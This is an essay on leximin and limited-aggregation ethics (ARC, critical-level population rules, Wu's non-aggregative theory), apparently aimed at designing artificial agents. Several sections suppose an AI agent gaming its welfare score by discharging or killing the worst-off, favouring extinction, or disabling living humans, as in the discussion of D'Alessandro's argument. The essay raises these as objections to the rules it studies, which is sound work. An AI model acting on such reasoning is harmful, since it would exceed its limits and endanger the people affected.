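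A leximin agent takes a minimum over people and then a maximum over plans, so it faces two biases, which work in opposite directions but don't cancel. If it compares 30 plans that leave the same 1,000 people equally well off, with fresh errors for each plan, the winning plan's estimated minimum is still about 2.7 standard deviations too low. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) discusses research on a related mixture, decision trees that alternate between maximizing and averaging. Evaluating a whole tree takes a lot of computation, so the researchers evaluate a random sample of it and infer the rest statistically. The most natural estimate is biased here too, and they use simulations to study two alternatives: the parametric bootstrap, which simulates fresh data from a fitted model, and hierarchical Bayesian inference, which estimates related quantities together.

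The problem is less serious when people's true levels are far apart, just as the expected disappointment in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, shrinks as the gap between the options' true values grows. If one person among the 1,000 is really six standard deviations below everyone else, she will have the lowest estimate about 99 per cent of the time. If she is only one standard deviation below, she will have the lowest estimate less than 2 per cent of the time, and the agent will nearly always give priority to someone better off.

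### Corrections and their costs

*Shrinkage* pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls harder the noisier the estimate is. If true levels vary across people with variance τ² around a mean m, and an estimate x has error variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) (x − m).

In the example with everyone at 50, τ is 0, so the correction moves every estimate to 50 and the agent no longer takes 14 units from one person to give another 1. But the agent must shrink people's starting levels before adding the effects of each option. If it shrinks the final welfare figures instead, and the errors are equally large for everyone, the correction rescales every figure in the same way. As long as τ is above 0, this preserves their order, so the leximin ranking of the options doesn't change.

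When the errors differ in size, shrinkage disadvantages people whom the agent knows little about. Let the mean be 50 and τ be 10. Ana's estimate is 20 with an error of 5, and Ben's is 10 with an error of 20, perhaps because he is homeless and has few records. Shrinkage raises Ana's estimate to 26 and Ben's to 42. If Ben's original estimate was accurate, the agent has given priority to Ana, who is better off, because Ben's welfare was harder to measure.

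The correction also depends on a good prior, or guess about how welfare varies. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply it to online experiments in which a company launches the product changes that tested best and then finds that their benefits were overstated. They learn the prior from data instead of assuming one. In the 2025 version of the paper, they caution that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, perhaps especially after selection, and add a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. Those experiments don't decide who gets absolute priority, but a leximin agent's estimates do, so a poor prior could lead it to overlook the worst-off person altogether. Shrinkage uses other people's welfare only as evidence about hers, so it doesn't by itself let their gains outweigh her loss.

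If the agent divides the 1,000 people into ten groups of 100 and applies leximin to the group averages, the lowest average is only about 0.15 standard deviations too low. But averaging reintroduces aggregation within each group, so the agent would let one person fall from 50 to 0 if the other 99 each gained a little over half a unit.

*Confidence bounds* don't add people's welfare together, but using them requires choosing which mistake is worse. If the agent ranks people by the lower end of a range that extends two standard errors either side of the estimate, Ana's figure is 10 and Ben's is −30, so Ben comes first. By the upper end, the figures are 30 and 50, so Ana does. Lower bounds protect people who might be very badly off, but they also favour people whose welfare is poorly measured. Upper bounds require strong evidence before anyone gets priority, and the evidence must be stronger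 in a larger population. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 1,000 equally well-off people at 5 per cent, the agent must ignore anyone whose estimate is less than 3.9 standard errors below the average. If the average is 50 and the standard error is 5, it would then miss a person whose true welfare is 35 about four times in five.

A *tolerance band* treats welfare levels as tied if they are close enough. This fixes the lifeboat case, in which a leximin agent abandoned five people because they would end up at 0.01 instead of 0. With a band of 0.1, these levels tie and the agent saves the five. But closeness isn't transitive. With a band of 5, 10 ties with 14 and 14 ties with 18, but 10 doesn't tie with 18. Fixed intervals such as 0–5 and 5–10 remove this inconsistency but treat 4.9 and 5.1 as different. If the agent breaks ties by comparing the next-worst position, it still doesn't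 sum welfare. If it breaks them by total welfare, as an engineer might prefer, the worst-off person can lose almost the full width of the band for small gains to others, and may lose that much again at the next decision.

### Reporting oneself worst off

People who know how a leximin agent works have a reason to exaggerate their hardship. Suppose Ana's welfare is 6, Ben's is 2, and the agent has 10 units to share out. If both tell the truth, it gives Ana 3 and Ben 7, and both end up at 9. If Ana claims to be at 0, the agent gives her 6 and Ben 4. This appears to leave both at 6, but Ana is actually at 12. Ben's best reply is to claim 0 as well. Each then gets 5 units, and the agent learns nothing from their reports.

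Maximizing the sum of welfare gives people a strong reason to overstate what they would gain, but no reason to lie about their welfare levels. ARC rewards people both for overstating their gains and for understating their levels, and someone whose claim is too weak to count may need to exaggerate only a little to pass the relevance threshold.

In some settings, nobody can gain by lying when a group follows leximin. Bei and colleagues (2022), whom Abernethy and colleagues cite, proved this for "cake sharing", in which the group chooses part of a divisible resource for everyone to use, such as the hours a hall will open. Each person reports which parts she likes, and her welfare is the amount of the chosen part that she likes.

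Suppose the hall can open for four hours a day, and Ana likes only the four morning hours while Ben likes only the four afternoon hours. A leximin agent opens it for two hours in the morning and two in the afternoon. If Ana claims to like only one morning hour, she gets one hour and Ben gets three. If she claims to like the whole day, the agent opens the hall all afternoon, because that satisfies both of them completely according to their reports, and she gets none of the hours she likes.

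People do best by reporting honestly here because the format gives them few ways to lie. Ana can report which hours she likes but not how badly she needs them, and the rules count an hour as worth the same to everyone. Leximin therefore gives Ana and Ben two hours each, even if she needs the hall for physiotherapy and he wants it for table tennis.

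## Leximin when the number of people can change

Leximin compares two welfare vectors position by position, so it can rank them only if they have the same number of entries. Many choices don't meet this condition. If an agent's plans affect how many people come into existence, one plan may lead to (9, 9) and another to (1, 9, 9), which has an entry with no counterpart in the first.

Rules that add up welfare also need an extra decision when the number of people can change, such as whether to compare totals or averages. Total welfare favours (1, 9, 9) over (9, 9), by 19 to 18, while average welfare favours (9, 9), by 9 to about 6.3. *Population ethics with thresholds*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, describes the step from fixed to changing populations as a fundamental challenge.

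### Comparing only the lowest levels

The simplest extension compares the lowest level in each vector and ignores how many people there are. It ranks (9, 9) above (1, 9, 9), so an agent can improve its score by arranging for the worst-off person not to be in the population, even though nobody gains. If the agent could remove people one at a time from a population at levels 1 to 10, each removal of the worst-off person would improve its score until only the person at 10 was left. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, makes a similar objection to a version of maximin that Walter Bossert proposed in 1990. Under that rule, a single person at 50 is better than any population, however large and happy, that includes someone at 49.

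Some people accept this consequence. *Yet another response to the repugnant conclusion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum revised in 2025, defends using leximin to rank worlds at a single moment. If two worlds are tied until one runs out of people, the world with an extra happy person is better. This rule ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2, 3), so creating someone with a life worth living can make the world worse.

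In the comments, the post's author suggested fixing this by cancelling people who have the same level in both worlds and comparing the rest. Another commenter showed that a version of this produces a cycle. Suppose Ana has level 2 and Ben has level 1 in the first world, they swap levels in the second, and Ana lives alone at level 2 in the third. The first world is at least as good as the third, because Ana's level is the same in both and Ben's life is worth living. The second is as good as the first by anonymity. But the third is better than the second, because Ana, the only person in both, is better off in the third.

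### Killing, preventing a birth and dropping someone from the count

An agent can shorten the vector (1, 9, 9) by killing the person with welfare 1, preventing her birth, or no longer counting her.

Whether killing her helps depends on what the entries measure. If they record the current welfare of everyone now alive, her death turns (1, 9, 9) into (9, 9). If they record lifetime welfare, she stays in the vector after she dies. Suppose her life so far is worth 0.4 and would be worth 1 if she lived on. Killing her produces (0.4, 9, 9), which leximin ranks below (1, 9, 9), so the agent has no reason to kill her. If the rest of her life would be bad for her, dying early may raise her lifetime welfare, but then maximising the sum also favours her death. Neither rule considers whether she consents, because the welfare vector doesn't include that information.

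*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) uses lifetime welfare in a model where birth dates, lengths of life and population size can vary. It also introduces an axiom called *independence of the utilities of the dead*, under which the welfare of people who have already died shouldn't affect choices about everyone else. Maximin violates this axiom because one dead person with a lifetime welfare of −50 can leave every option tied. Leximin then compares the next-worst-off people, so with a fixed population the dead person's welfare doesn't affect the choice.

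The forum post's ranking would also fail the test if we applied it to whole lives. It ranks (9, 9, 12) above (9, 9), so creating a person with welfare 12 counts as an improvement. If we include someone long dead who had welfare 20, we compare (9, 9, 12, 20) with (9, 9, 20). Creating the same person now counts as making things worse, because the third position is 12 in the larger population and 20 in the smaller one.

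Dropping someone from the count is a bookkeeping mistake that an agent can exploit. A hospital system that scores only the patients on its ward can raise its lowest score by discharging the sickest one, who may then get worse at home. A designer can prevent this by fixing the list in advance to include everyone alive whom any option affects. If welfare is also measured over whole lifetimes, a fixed list removes the incentive to get rid of existing people to improve the score. This approach doesn't help with possible people, because someone who is never born has no lifetime welfare level.

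### Filling the gap with a critical level

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) study critical-level leximin in *Leximin population ethics*. Kamaga (2017), *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles*, defines it as a rule that adds entries of a fixed number α to the shorter vector until both have the same length, then applies ordinary leximin. The added entries don't represent anybody. Adding a person at exactly α, without affecting anyone else, therefore makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

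With a critical level of 0, (9, 9) becomes (0, 9, 9), and (1, 9, 9) is better because 1 exceeds 0. With a critical level of 5, (9, 9) becomes (5, 9, 9), and (1, 9, 9) is worse. The table compares these two settings. In it, 0 is the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and the rows about births assume that nobody already alive is affected.

| Choice | Critical level 0 | Critical level 5 |
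|---|---|---|
| (9, 9) or (1, 9, 9) | (1, 9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Whether to add a person at 3 | Add | Don't add |
| (100, 100) or (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (100, 100) |
| (100, 100) or (6, 6, 6) | (6, 6, 6) | (6, 6, 6) |
| No births, or a million people with one at 3 and the rest at 90 | A million people | No births |
| No births, or a million people with one at −1 and the rest at 90 | No births | No births |

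With a critical level of 0, the rule satisfies the *mere addition principle*, under which adding someone with a life worth living never makes things worse. But it also implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. One extra person is enough for this result under critical-level leximin, while total utilitarianism requires an enormous number. In the third row, the larger population ranks higher because its lowest level, 1, exceeds the 0 that fills the gap in the smaller population.

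Raising the critical level to 5 avoids the repugnant conclusion but gives up mere addition, and the problem reappears for lives just above 5. Zuber objects that the rule ranks a population with lives barely above the critical level over a population with excellent lives if the first has just one more person, as in the fourth row.

These drawbacks are hard to avoid. Suppose we accept mere addition, so that (1, 100, 100) is at least as good as (100, 100). Hammond equity and strong Pareto imply that (2, 2, 2) is better than (1, 100, 100), by the same chain of small steps as with a fixed population, so (2, 2, 2) is also better than (100, 100). Zuber cites a similar result by Erik Carlson that uses a weaker condition than Hammond equity.

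Critical-level leximin avoids one problem of its additive counterpart, which sums the amounts by which people exceed the critical level. With a critical level of 5, adding one person at −1 contributes −6 to that sum, and adding ten people at 4 contributes −10. The additive rule therefore ranks adding the one person, whose life is worse than nothing, above adding the ten, an instance of what Gustaf Arrhenius called the *sadistic conclusion*. Critical-level leximin pads the smaller group with nine entries of 5 and compares the lowest entries, −1 and 4, so it ranks adding the ten people higher.

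### Can the critical level vary?

Kamaga uses an axiom called *existence independence*, under which adding the same people to both options doesn't change their ranking. This rules out letting the critical level depend on who already exists, which a designer might otherwise try in order to avoid these trade-offs. Suppose that a population P is as good as P with an extra person at 5. If we add another population Q to both sides, P and Q together are as good as P, Q and the extra person. If we then remove P from both sides, Q is as good as Q with the extra person. A critical level for one population is therefore a critical level for all.

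Arlegi Pérez, Ballester Oyarzun and Nieto Vázquez (2000), in *Variable population egalitarian ethics and the critical-level*, prove that filling the missing places in the shorter vector with a strictly monotonic critical level, one that always rises with people's welfare, makes the ranking intransitive. For example, suppose the critical level is the average welfare in the shorter vector. Leximin ranks (0, 7, 8) above (0, 6, 21). Their averages are 5 and 9, so the first is as good as (0, 5, 7, 8) and the second is as good as (0, 6, 9, 21). But leximin ranks (0, 6, 9, 21) above (0, 5, 7, 8), which reverses the original ranking. The problem disappears if the critical level need only be weakly monotonic. Blackorby and colleagues also consider a "positional-extension" leximin that allows the critical level to vary, but they argue that a constant level is ethically more attractive.

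Zuber's own proposal adjusts maximin for population size. He multiplies the lowest level by a weight that never falls as the population grows, but leaves it unchanged if it is negative. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for one, two and three people, (9, 9, 9) scores 15.75 and beats (10, 10), which scores 15. But (6, 6, 6) scores only 10.5 and loses to (100, 100), which scores 150. Zuber proves that his rule avoids the sadistic conclusion, and that it avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if the weights have an upper limit. However, (1, 9, 9) scores 1.75 and (9, 9) scores 13.5, so an agent following the rule still prefers a world without the worst-off person.

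### One bad life against the whole future

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem with critical-level leximin. If every existing person fares equally well either way, the rule ranks it better that nobody is born if even one future person would be below the critical level. The other 999,999 people at 90 don't affect the ranking, because leximin compares outcomes from the worst off upwards and stops at the first difference. At a critical level of 0, the agent would therefore favour human extinction by childlessness if it expected even one future life to be worse than nothing. Setting the level at −10 would prevent this in the example, but the agent would then count creating someone at −9 as an improvement.

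Counting lifetime welfare doesn't protect people who are already alive from this reasoning. Suppose two people will reach lifetime levels of 60 and 70 if they live on and have descendants, one of whom will be at −1. If the agent kills them now, their levels will be 30 and 40. With a critical level of 0, the lowest entry is 0 if they die and −1 if they live, so leximin favours killing them because their deaths prevent that descendant's birth. The forum post says in a footnote that its ranking needn't imply support for extinction whenever someone is suffering, because it evaluates only one moment. But this example shows that evaluating whole lives doesn't by itself remove the implication.

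### D'Alessandro's argument about non-aggregative AI

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI could follow a respectable moral theory and still endanger humanity. He discusses several forms of deontology, the family of theories in which duties don't depend mainly on how good the overall consequences are. One is the philosopher John Taurek's non-aggregative view, and the argument against it is roughly as follows.

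1. Each person suffers only her own death, so a million deaths are no greater a harm than one.
2. There is therefore no more moral reason to prevent a million deaths than to prevent one.
3. An agent that must choose between saving a few and saving many needs some other procedure. It can choose arbitrarily, toss a fair coin, hold a lottery weighted by numbers, or save the many on grounds other than the size of the harm.
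4. Arbitrary choices and lotteries are unsafe. Between extinction and the loss of half the population, even the weighted lottery leaves a one-in-three chance of extinction.
5. Saving the many on other grounds is not much safer. On Tom Dougherty's version, the agent must desire each stranger's survival equally and fulfil as many of those desires as it can. But this doesn't determine how lives compare with other ends, so the agent might care more about something incompatible with human life.

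D'Alessandro concludes that non-aggregative deontology is "indifferent to safety at best and actively inimical to it at worst".

The second step of this argument does not hold for leximin. As in the lifeboat case, when everyone has the same amount to lose, leximin favours the option in which fewer people die, so it chooses the loss of half the population over extinction without a lottery. D'Alessandro notes that partial aggregation, the family that includes ARC, also avoids the indifference, because it adds up harms of the same kind.

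But that verdict again depends on an exact tie, and when there is no tie, leximin can give a worse verdict than indifference. Suppose one option leaves one person dead with welfare 0 and seven alive with welfare 100, and the other kills all eight slightly later, with welfare 0.01 each. Leximin favours killing all eight. An agent that satisfies the strongest individual claim would let the one person die, since she would gain only 0.01 from the second option and each of the others would lose 99.99.

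D'Alessandro's more dramatic scenarios, in which an AI sets out to end humanity, rest on other premises. One is that causing harm is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater. Having a child causes someone to experience both pains and pleasures, so it is wrong unless the pleasures are dramatically greater. A contractualist version of the argument reaches the same conclusion because nobody can consent to being born. If an AI accepts this conclusion and expects people to use it to create at least 10²³ new beings, it may decide to disable the roughly 10¹⁰ living humans first. This decision weighs a smaller number of wrongs against a larger one, so it relies on adding up wrongs across people, and Taurek would reject it.

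### Three replies

A designer can forbid the agent from killing and let leximin rank the remaining options. This blocks the plan to kill two people so that their descendant is never born, but the agent could still prevent births in other ways. D'Alessandro suggests that an AI might permissibly persuade people to stop having children, perhaps by convincing a few powerful leaders. He also doubts that adding absolute prohibitions is a simple fix, partly because almost every act carries some risk of serious harm.

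A second reply appeals to agent-relative duties, which require each agent to avoid killing people but not to minimize the number of killings in the world. D'Alessandro grants that an AI with only such duties presumably wouldn't eliminate humans to stop them from having children. But it might act now to prevent its own future wrongs, or it might also prefer a world in which others commit fewer wrongs. Leximin alone can't provide such duties, because it ranks outcomes without regard to who brings them about.

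The third reply is that only people who do or will exist have claims. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, attribute this view to Scanlon, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick. On this view, killing everyone is wrong because the victims have claims to go on living. In the example above, the two existing people would each lose 30 units, so their claims are much stronger than that of a descendant whose life would be 1 unit worse than nothing. But the view gives weaker grounds for objecting to extinction through voluntary childlessness. The descendant would have a complaint if she were born, while people who would have been happy have none if they never exist. D'Alessandro reports that Finneron-Burns finds no obvious moral objection to voluntary extinction. Frick does object, on the ground that humanity as a whole has a value that doesn't depend on anyone's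 claim.

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that contractualists, who judge principles by whether each person could reasonably reject them, needn't deny that possible people have claims. Following Parfit, they say that existence can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. If so, a possible person at 90 could have a claim to be created, and if it counted at full strength, it would outweigh the claim of a possible person at −1 not to be created. An agent that satisfied the strongest claim would then favour the future that critical-level leximin rejects. It might also sacrifice existing people to create new ones, but Beard and Kaczmarek point out that claims to exist differ in kind from the claims of people already alive and could have lower priority.

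## Competing claims and Voorhoeve's relevance threshold

Under the pure pairwise claims rule, an agent works out how strong a complaint each person would have against each option, then chooses the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Nagel proposed comparing people in pairs like this to respect the separateness of each person's life. Scanlon's contractualism leads to much the same rule, because it lets people object to a principle only as individuals.

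This rule can conflict with leximin, which compares only levels. Suppose Ana and Ben end up at (20, 90) under one option and (21, 50) under another. Leximin selects the second. If we measure complaints by the size of the loss alone, Ben's complaint against the second option is 40 and Ana's against the first is 1, so the pairwise rule selects the first. If the second option gave (80, 50) instead, Ana's complaint against the first would rise to 60 and the pairwise rule would select the second. Ana's level under the first option is still 20, but her complaint against it also depends on what she would get under the second.

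A fuller measure, such as the earlier difference in square roots, also accounts for her level. But Voorhoeve (2015) points out in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* that neither the gain nor the level has absolute priority. He adds that Nagel sometimes wrote as though pairwise comparison always favoured the worst-off person, which doesn't follow once the size of the gain counts.

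The pure pairwise rule shares leximin's difficulty with near ties. If one drowning swimmer has a claim of 100 and five others have claims of 99 because they are slightly older, the agent saves the one. Like leximin, the rule puts one death ahead of any number of paralyses. van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, argues that Scanlon's restriction to individual objections is "too successful" in limiting aggregation here. Scanlon didn't want this result either, and in a passage that Tomlin quotes, he suggests that numbers should count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one.

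### The five clauses of ARC

Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims turns this suggestion into a rule with five clauses.

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the lower the level from which she would gain it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
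5. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

For a choice between two options, an agent could apply these clauses as follows.

1. Find the option that is better for each person, and ignore anyone who fares equally well under both.
2. Calculate the strength s of her claim to that option from her gain and from her level under the other option.
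3. Find the strongest claim S on the other side, and discard her claim if s is less than tS, where t is the relevance threshold.
4. Add up the remaining claims on each side and choose the option with the larger total.

Voorhoeve gives no formula for s and no value for t. He discusses only choices under certainty in which the claims to an option are either all relevant or all irrelevant. When a group contains claims of different strengths, the third step is only one way to read clause 4.

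To run the algorithm, suppose that a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from severe impairment 40, and a claim to be saved from mild impairment 15. Let t be one third. These figures measure the strength of claims, not levels of welfare.

| Choice | Minimum strength to count against the strongest claim | Totals | Agent helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death or two severe impairments | 33.3 | 100 and 80 | The one |
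| One death or ten severe impairments | 33.3 | 100 and 400 | The ten |
| One death or a million mild impairments | 33.3 | 100 and 0 | The one |
| One severe impairment or ten mild impairments | 13.3 | 40 and 150 | The ten |

Under ARC, therefore, enough severe impairments can outweigh a death, and enough mild impairments can outweigh a severe one, but no number of mild impairments can outweigh a death. These comparisons can form a cycle when all three harms are at stake.

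The threshold also creates a jump. A million claims of strength 33 get no weight against a death, while three claims of strength 34 add up to 102 and outweigh it. An agent that slightly overestimates how bad a condition is could therefore let someone die to help people whose claims shouldn't have counted. The philosopher Alec Walen would avoid the jump by letting relevance decrease gradually.

### Public opinion and health budgets

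Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Respondents judged whether any number of cases of paraplegia, or any number of mild headaches, could take priority over saving a young adult's life. About 64 per cent said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, as ARC implies. Another 31 per cent said no to both, as maximin and the pure pairwise rule imply, and only 4 per cent said yes to both. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is unrepresentative, probably even of philosophers, since people interested in aggregation were more likely to respond.

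The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that ARC condemns every existing public health system, because they all spend money on minor ailments that they could spend on saving lives. Voorhoeve replies that a minor ailment sometimes has serious complications, as when an untreated cold becomes a life-threatening lung infection, and the people who would suffer these have relevant claims. He also argues, appealing to clause 2, that if citizens will pay more for a health service that treats their minor ailments, the extra money wouldn't otherwise be available for saving lives, so the two kinds of claim don't compete. An agent that treated its budget as fixed would miss this and refuse treatments that take no money away from saving lives.

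In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments competing for funding from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people. On grounds of cost-effectiveness, they recommended putting tooth-capping ahead of treating appendicitis. The public was outraged, which Voorhoeve takes as support for ARC. Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion for the people who would die. The case counts against simply adding up benefits, but it doesn't favour ARC over the pure pairwise rule or leximin, since all three put appendicitis first.

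### What a person could claim from her own point of view

Voorhoeve's justification for the threshold starts from the idea that people may favour themselves to some extent. Suppose a man is about to become paraplegic, a stranger is about to die, and the man's own resources can save only one of them. Voorhoeve thinks the man may save himself, though saving the stranger would be admirable. If the man were facing only a headache, he would have to save the stranger.

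Voorhoeve defines the *permissible personal perspective* as the standpoint of someone who cares about herself as much as morality permits, and about strangers as little as it permits. A claim is relevant if its holder could, from this perspective, rank it at least as high as the strongest competing claim. An agent choosing between strangers imagines itself in each person's position in turn. From everyone's permissible perspective, saving a life takes priority over relieving headaches. These perspectives conflict when a life competes with paraplegia, and Voorhoeve thinks the agent should then satisfy the greatest sum of claims.

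If people may count their own claims at up to k times their actual strength, a claim of strength s is relevant against a stronger claim of strength S when ks is at least S, so the threshold t is 1/k. A threshold of one third means that people may favour themselves by a factor of three. A severe impairment then counts as 120 from the sufferer's point of view, which is more than the stranger's 100, while a mild impairment counts as only 45.

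If morality forbids all favouritism towards oneself, k is 1 and only claims as strong as the strongest competing claim are relevant. ARC then differs from the pure pairwise rule mainly in how it handles exact ties. As k increases without limit, every claim becomes relevant and ARC becomes a sum of all claims. Van Gils suggests that a very demanding morality would bring ARC close to utilitarianism, but Voorhoeve's criterion implies that it would move ARC further from utilitarianism when one strong claim faces many weaker ones.

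van Gils also argues that reasonable people can disagree about how far someone may favour herself. They can live with this disagreement when each person decides for herself, but an institution needs a settled answer so that people know what to expect. The same applies to an artificial agent that allocates care across a population. Its designer must choose one value of t, and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't determine whether it should be a third or a tenth.

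### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

John Halstead objects that ARC is merely one of endless ways to modify the aggregative and non-aggregative approaches to fit our intuitions. Voorhoeve replies that it is right to test moral principles partly by whether they explain judgments we are confident about. He also denies that ARC's modification is arbitrary, because the difference between claims a person could and couldn't press for herself matters within the non-aggregative approach itself.

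Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, doubts that a person's permission to favour himself is relevant to what a third party should do. Suppose a third party must choose between saving B's arm and saving C's life. B might be permitted to save his own arm if the choice were his, but he can accept that the third party should save C. ARC gives the same verdict for one arm against one life. Schönherr argues that B's special reason to favour his own arm isn't a reason for anyone else, so it is unclear why it should determine whether a third party counts arms at all.

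He also argues, in a passage van Gils quotes, that the rationale begs the question. If I may not let a stranger die to cure my own headache, that might explain why a third party shouldn't give our claims equal weight. It doesn't explain why the third party should give my claim no weight, rather than weight in proportion to its strength, for instance through an extremely biased coin toss. Presumably the coin toss is wrong because my claim is irrelevant, but the argument was supposed to establish that my claim is irrelevant.

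van Gils replies that the personal perspective only sorts claims into relevant and irrelevant ones, and that ignoring the irrelevant ones needs a separate argument. He suggests that people would agree to satisfy the stronger claim directly because they need an efficient rule that they can teach and that resolves the conflict. This is a weak basis for ignoring a billion people, since adding up all the claims would also resolve the conflict and is at least as easy to teach.

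Halstead makes a related objection, that the argument is circular. A person with a headache can't press her claim against a stranger's life when we compare the two alone, but this doesn't show that a billion people with headaches couldn't press their claims together. We need a prior reason to compare people one at a time. Voorhoeve accepts this, and says his rationale starts by assuming that the non-aggregative approach has merit, then explains which departures from it are especially serious. On that reading, the argument helps someone who already accepts both pairwise comparison and some adding up to decide where to draw the line, but it gives a utilitarian no reason to draw one.

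### Wu's alternative: never adding

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a manuscript by the philosopher Patrick Wu, argues that no such compromise is stable. Wu asks how much it matters if a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people each wait a few extra minutes for a show because a careless stage manager forgot to call the conductor. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about small harms to many people are unreliable, and we shouldn't trust the intuition that we should delay the show to help a stagehand who has collapsed. If it matters little even when nothing weighs against it, harms to different people apparently don't add up, and we have no reason to think that cases of paralysis add up either. Wu finds it baffling to reply that how much the delay matters depends on the alternatives, because a leaking sink matters more than a wobbly table even if the leak isn't worth repairing.

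A defender of ARC can reply that ARC concerns whom to help and needn't measure how bad an outcome is. She can accept that the delay is terrible in total and still say that nobody in the audience could press their own claim against the stagehand's. But an agent following ARC would then sometimes knowingly choose the worse outcome. Wu also concedes that intuitions conflict, since a thousand deaths seem disastrous in a way that one death doesn't. He therefore relies partly on an analogy with traits such as curiosity. One person can be far more curious than another, but two mildly curious people don't have a combined curiosity that we could compare with a third person's.

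Wu's own theory has three principles.

- **Separateness:** the moral significance of what happens to different people has no sum.
- **No Multiplicity:** the agent may not use the same person's interests to justify an action to more than one other person.
- **Minimax Complaint:** the agent should act so that, after it has given the best justifications available, the strongest remaining complaint is as weak as possible.

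The agent pairs people who lose with people who gain, using each person at most once. Suppose it can give Alice $1,000 or give Bob and Carol $900 each. If it helps Alice, it can justify this to Bob by pointing to her gain, but it can't use her gain again to answer Carol, who has a complaint worth about $900. If it helps Bob and Carol, it can justify this to Alice by pointing to Bob's gain, which leaves her with only a weak complaint. It therefore helps Bob and Carol, although it would help Alice if only Carol were competing with her. The pure pairwise rule would help Alice in both cases.

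Wu leaves the strength of the remaining complaints to intuition. If we take it to be the difference between the two people's stakes, his theory differs from ARC on whether to prevent one death or ten severe impairments. Saving the ten leaves the dying person with a complaint of 100 − 40 = 60, while saving her leaves nine people with complaints of 40 each. The agent therefore saves her, and would do so even if the alternative were to prevent a million severe impairments.

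If complaints are measured this way, two or more people with equal claims of strength s defeat one person with a claim of strength S only if S − s is less than s, which means that s must be more than half of S. For two people, this is the same as asking whether 2s exceeds S, so Wu's theory gives the same verdict as adding their claims. Adding more people makes no difference, so the theory avoids a finite exchange rate between large and small losses.

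## Mixed groups and the argument that one must always aggregate

So far, everyone on the same side of a choice has had a claim of the same strength, but real groups are mixed. The fourth clause of ARC discards claims that are too weak relative to the strongest competing claim, and Tomlin points out that this is ambiguous in a mixed group. Under *anchoring by competition*, a claim counts if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. Under *anchoring by strength*, the comparison is with the strongest claim on either side.

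Suppose one group contains a dying person and some people facing mild impairments, and the other contains people facing severe impairments. If we compare each claim with the strongest claim it competes against (anchoring by competition), the mild impairments count, because they compete only with severe impairments. If we compare each claim with the strongest claim in either group (anchoring by strength), the mild impairments don't count, because someone in their own group is dying. Tomlin calls this the *anchoring problem*. The problem went unnoticed because both methods give the same result when everyone in a group has the same claim.

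### Equal additions that reverse a verdict

The strengths used earlier were 100 for a claim against death, 40 for severe impairment and 15 for mild impairment, with a relevance threshold of one third. With these values, an agent that can save either one person from death or ten people from severe impairment saves the ten, because their claims total 400 against 100.

Suppose 21 people facing mild impairments now join each side. If the agent anchors by competition, it compares the claims of the 21 on the dying person's side with a severe impairment. Those claims need a strength of at least 13.3, so they all count and add 315. The agent compares the claims of the 21 who joined the ten with a death. Those claims need a strength of at least 33.3, so none of them count. The totals are now 415 and 400, and the agent saves the dying person's group, although both sides gained the same claims.

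Tomlin adds ten people to each side, which would be too few to change the verdict at these strengths. He objects that the rule violates *Equal Consideration for Equal Claims*, the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight. The rule can even count a weaker claim and ignore a stronger one. If the people who joined the ten had claims of 30, the agent would still ignore them while counting the claims of 15 on the other side.

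He also describes a more extreme case. Suppose the dying person's claim is 110 and only three people face severe impairments, so the three win by 120 to 110. One person facing a mild impairment then joins the dying person, and a billion join the three. The dying person's group now wins by 125 to 120, so the agent switches to it.

Voorhoeve and Kamm defend some of the odd verdicts of limited aggregation by arguing that it would be disrespectful to let someone die in order to prevent mild impairments. Tomlin replies that this doesn't help here, because the agent was already going to let the person die for the sake of the three. That was not disrespectful, and it is hard to see why it would become so when a billion others would also benefit.

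### The lifeboat that turns around

Anchoring by strength treats equal claims equally, because it compares every claim with the same anchor, but adding a claim to a group can make that group lose. In Tomlin's example, a lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairments or ten facing severe ones. The crew heads for the 100, whose claims total 1,500 against 400 for the ten. Then the crew learns that a dying person is with the 100. The mild impairments no longer count, because they are too weak relative to a death, so the larger group's total falls to 100, while the ten still have 400. The crew must turn around and leave behind the dying person as well as the 100.

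This violates what Tomlin calls the *Principle of Addition*, under which adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth saving. Van Gils adds a similar principle, that strengthening a claim can't make its group less worth saving. If nobody joined the 100 but one of them became fatally ill, the crew would also turn around.

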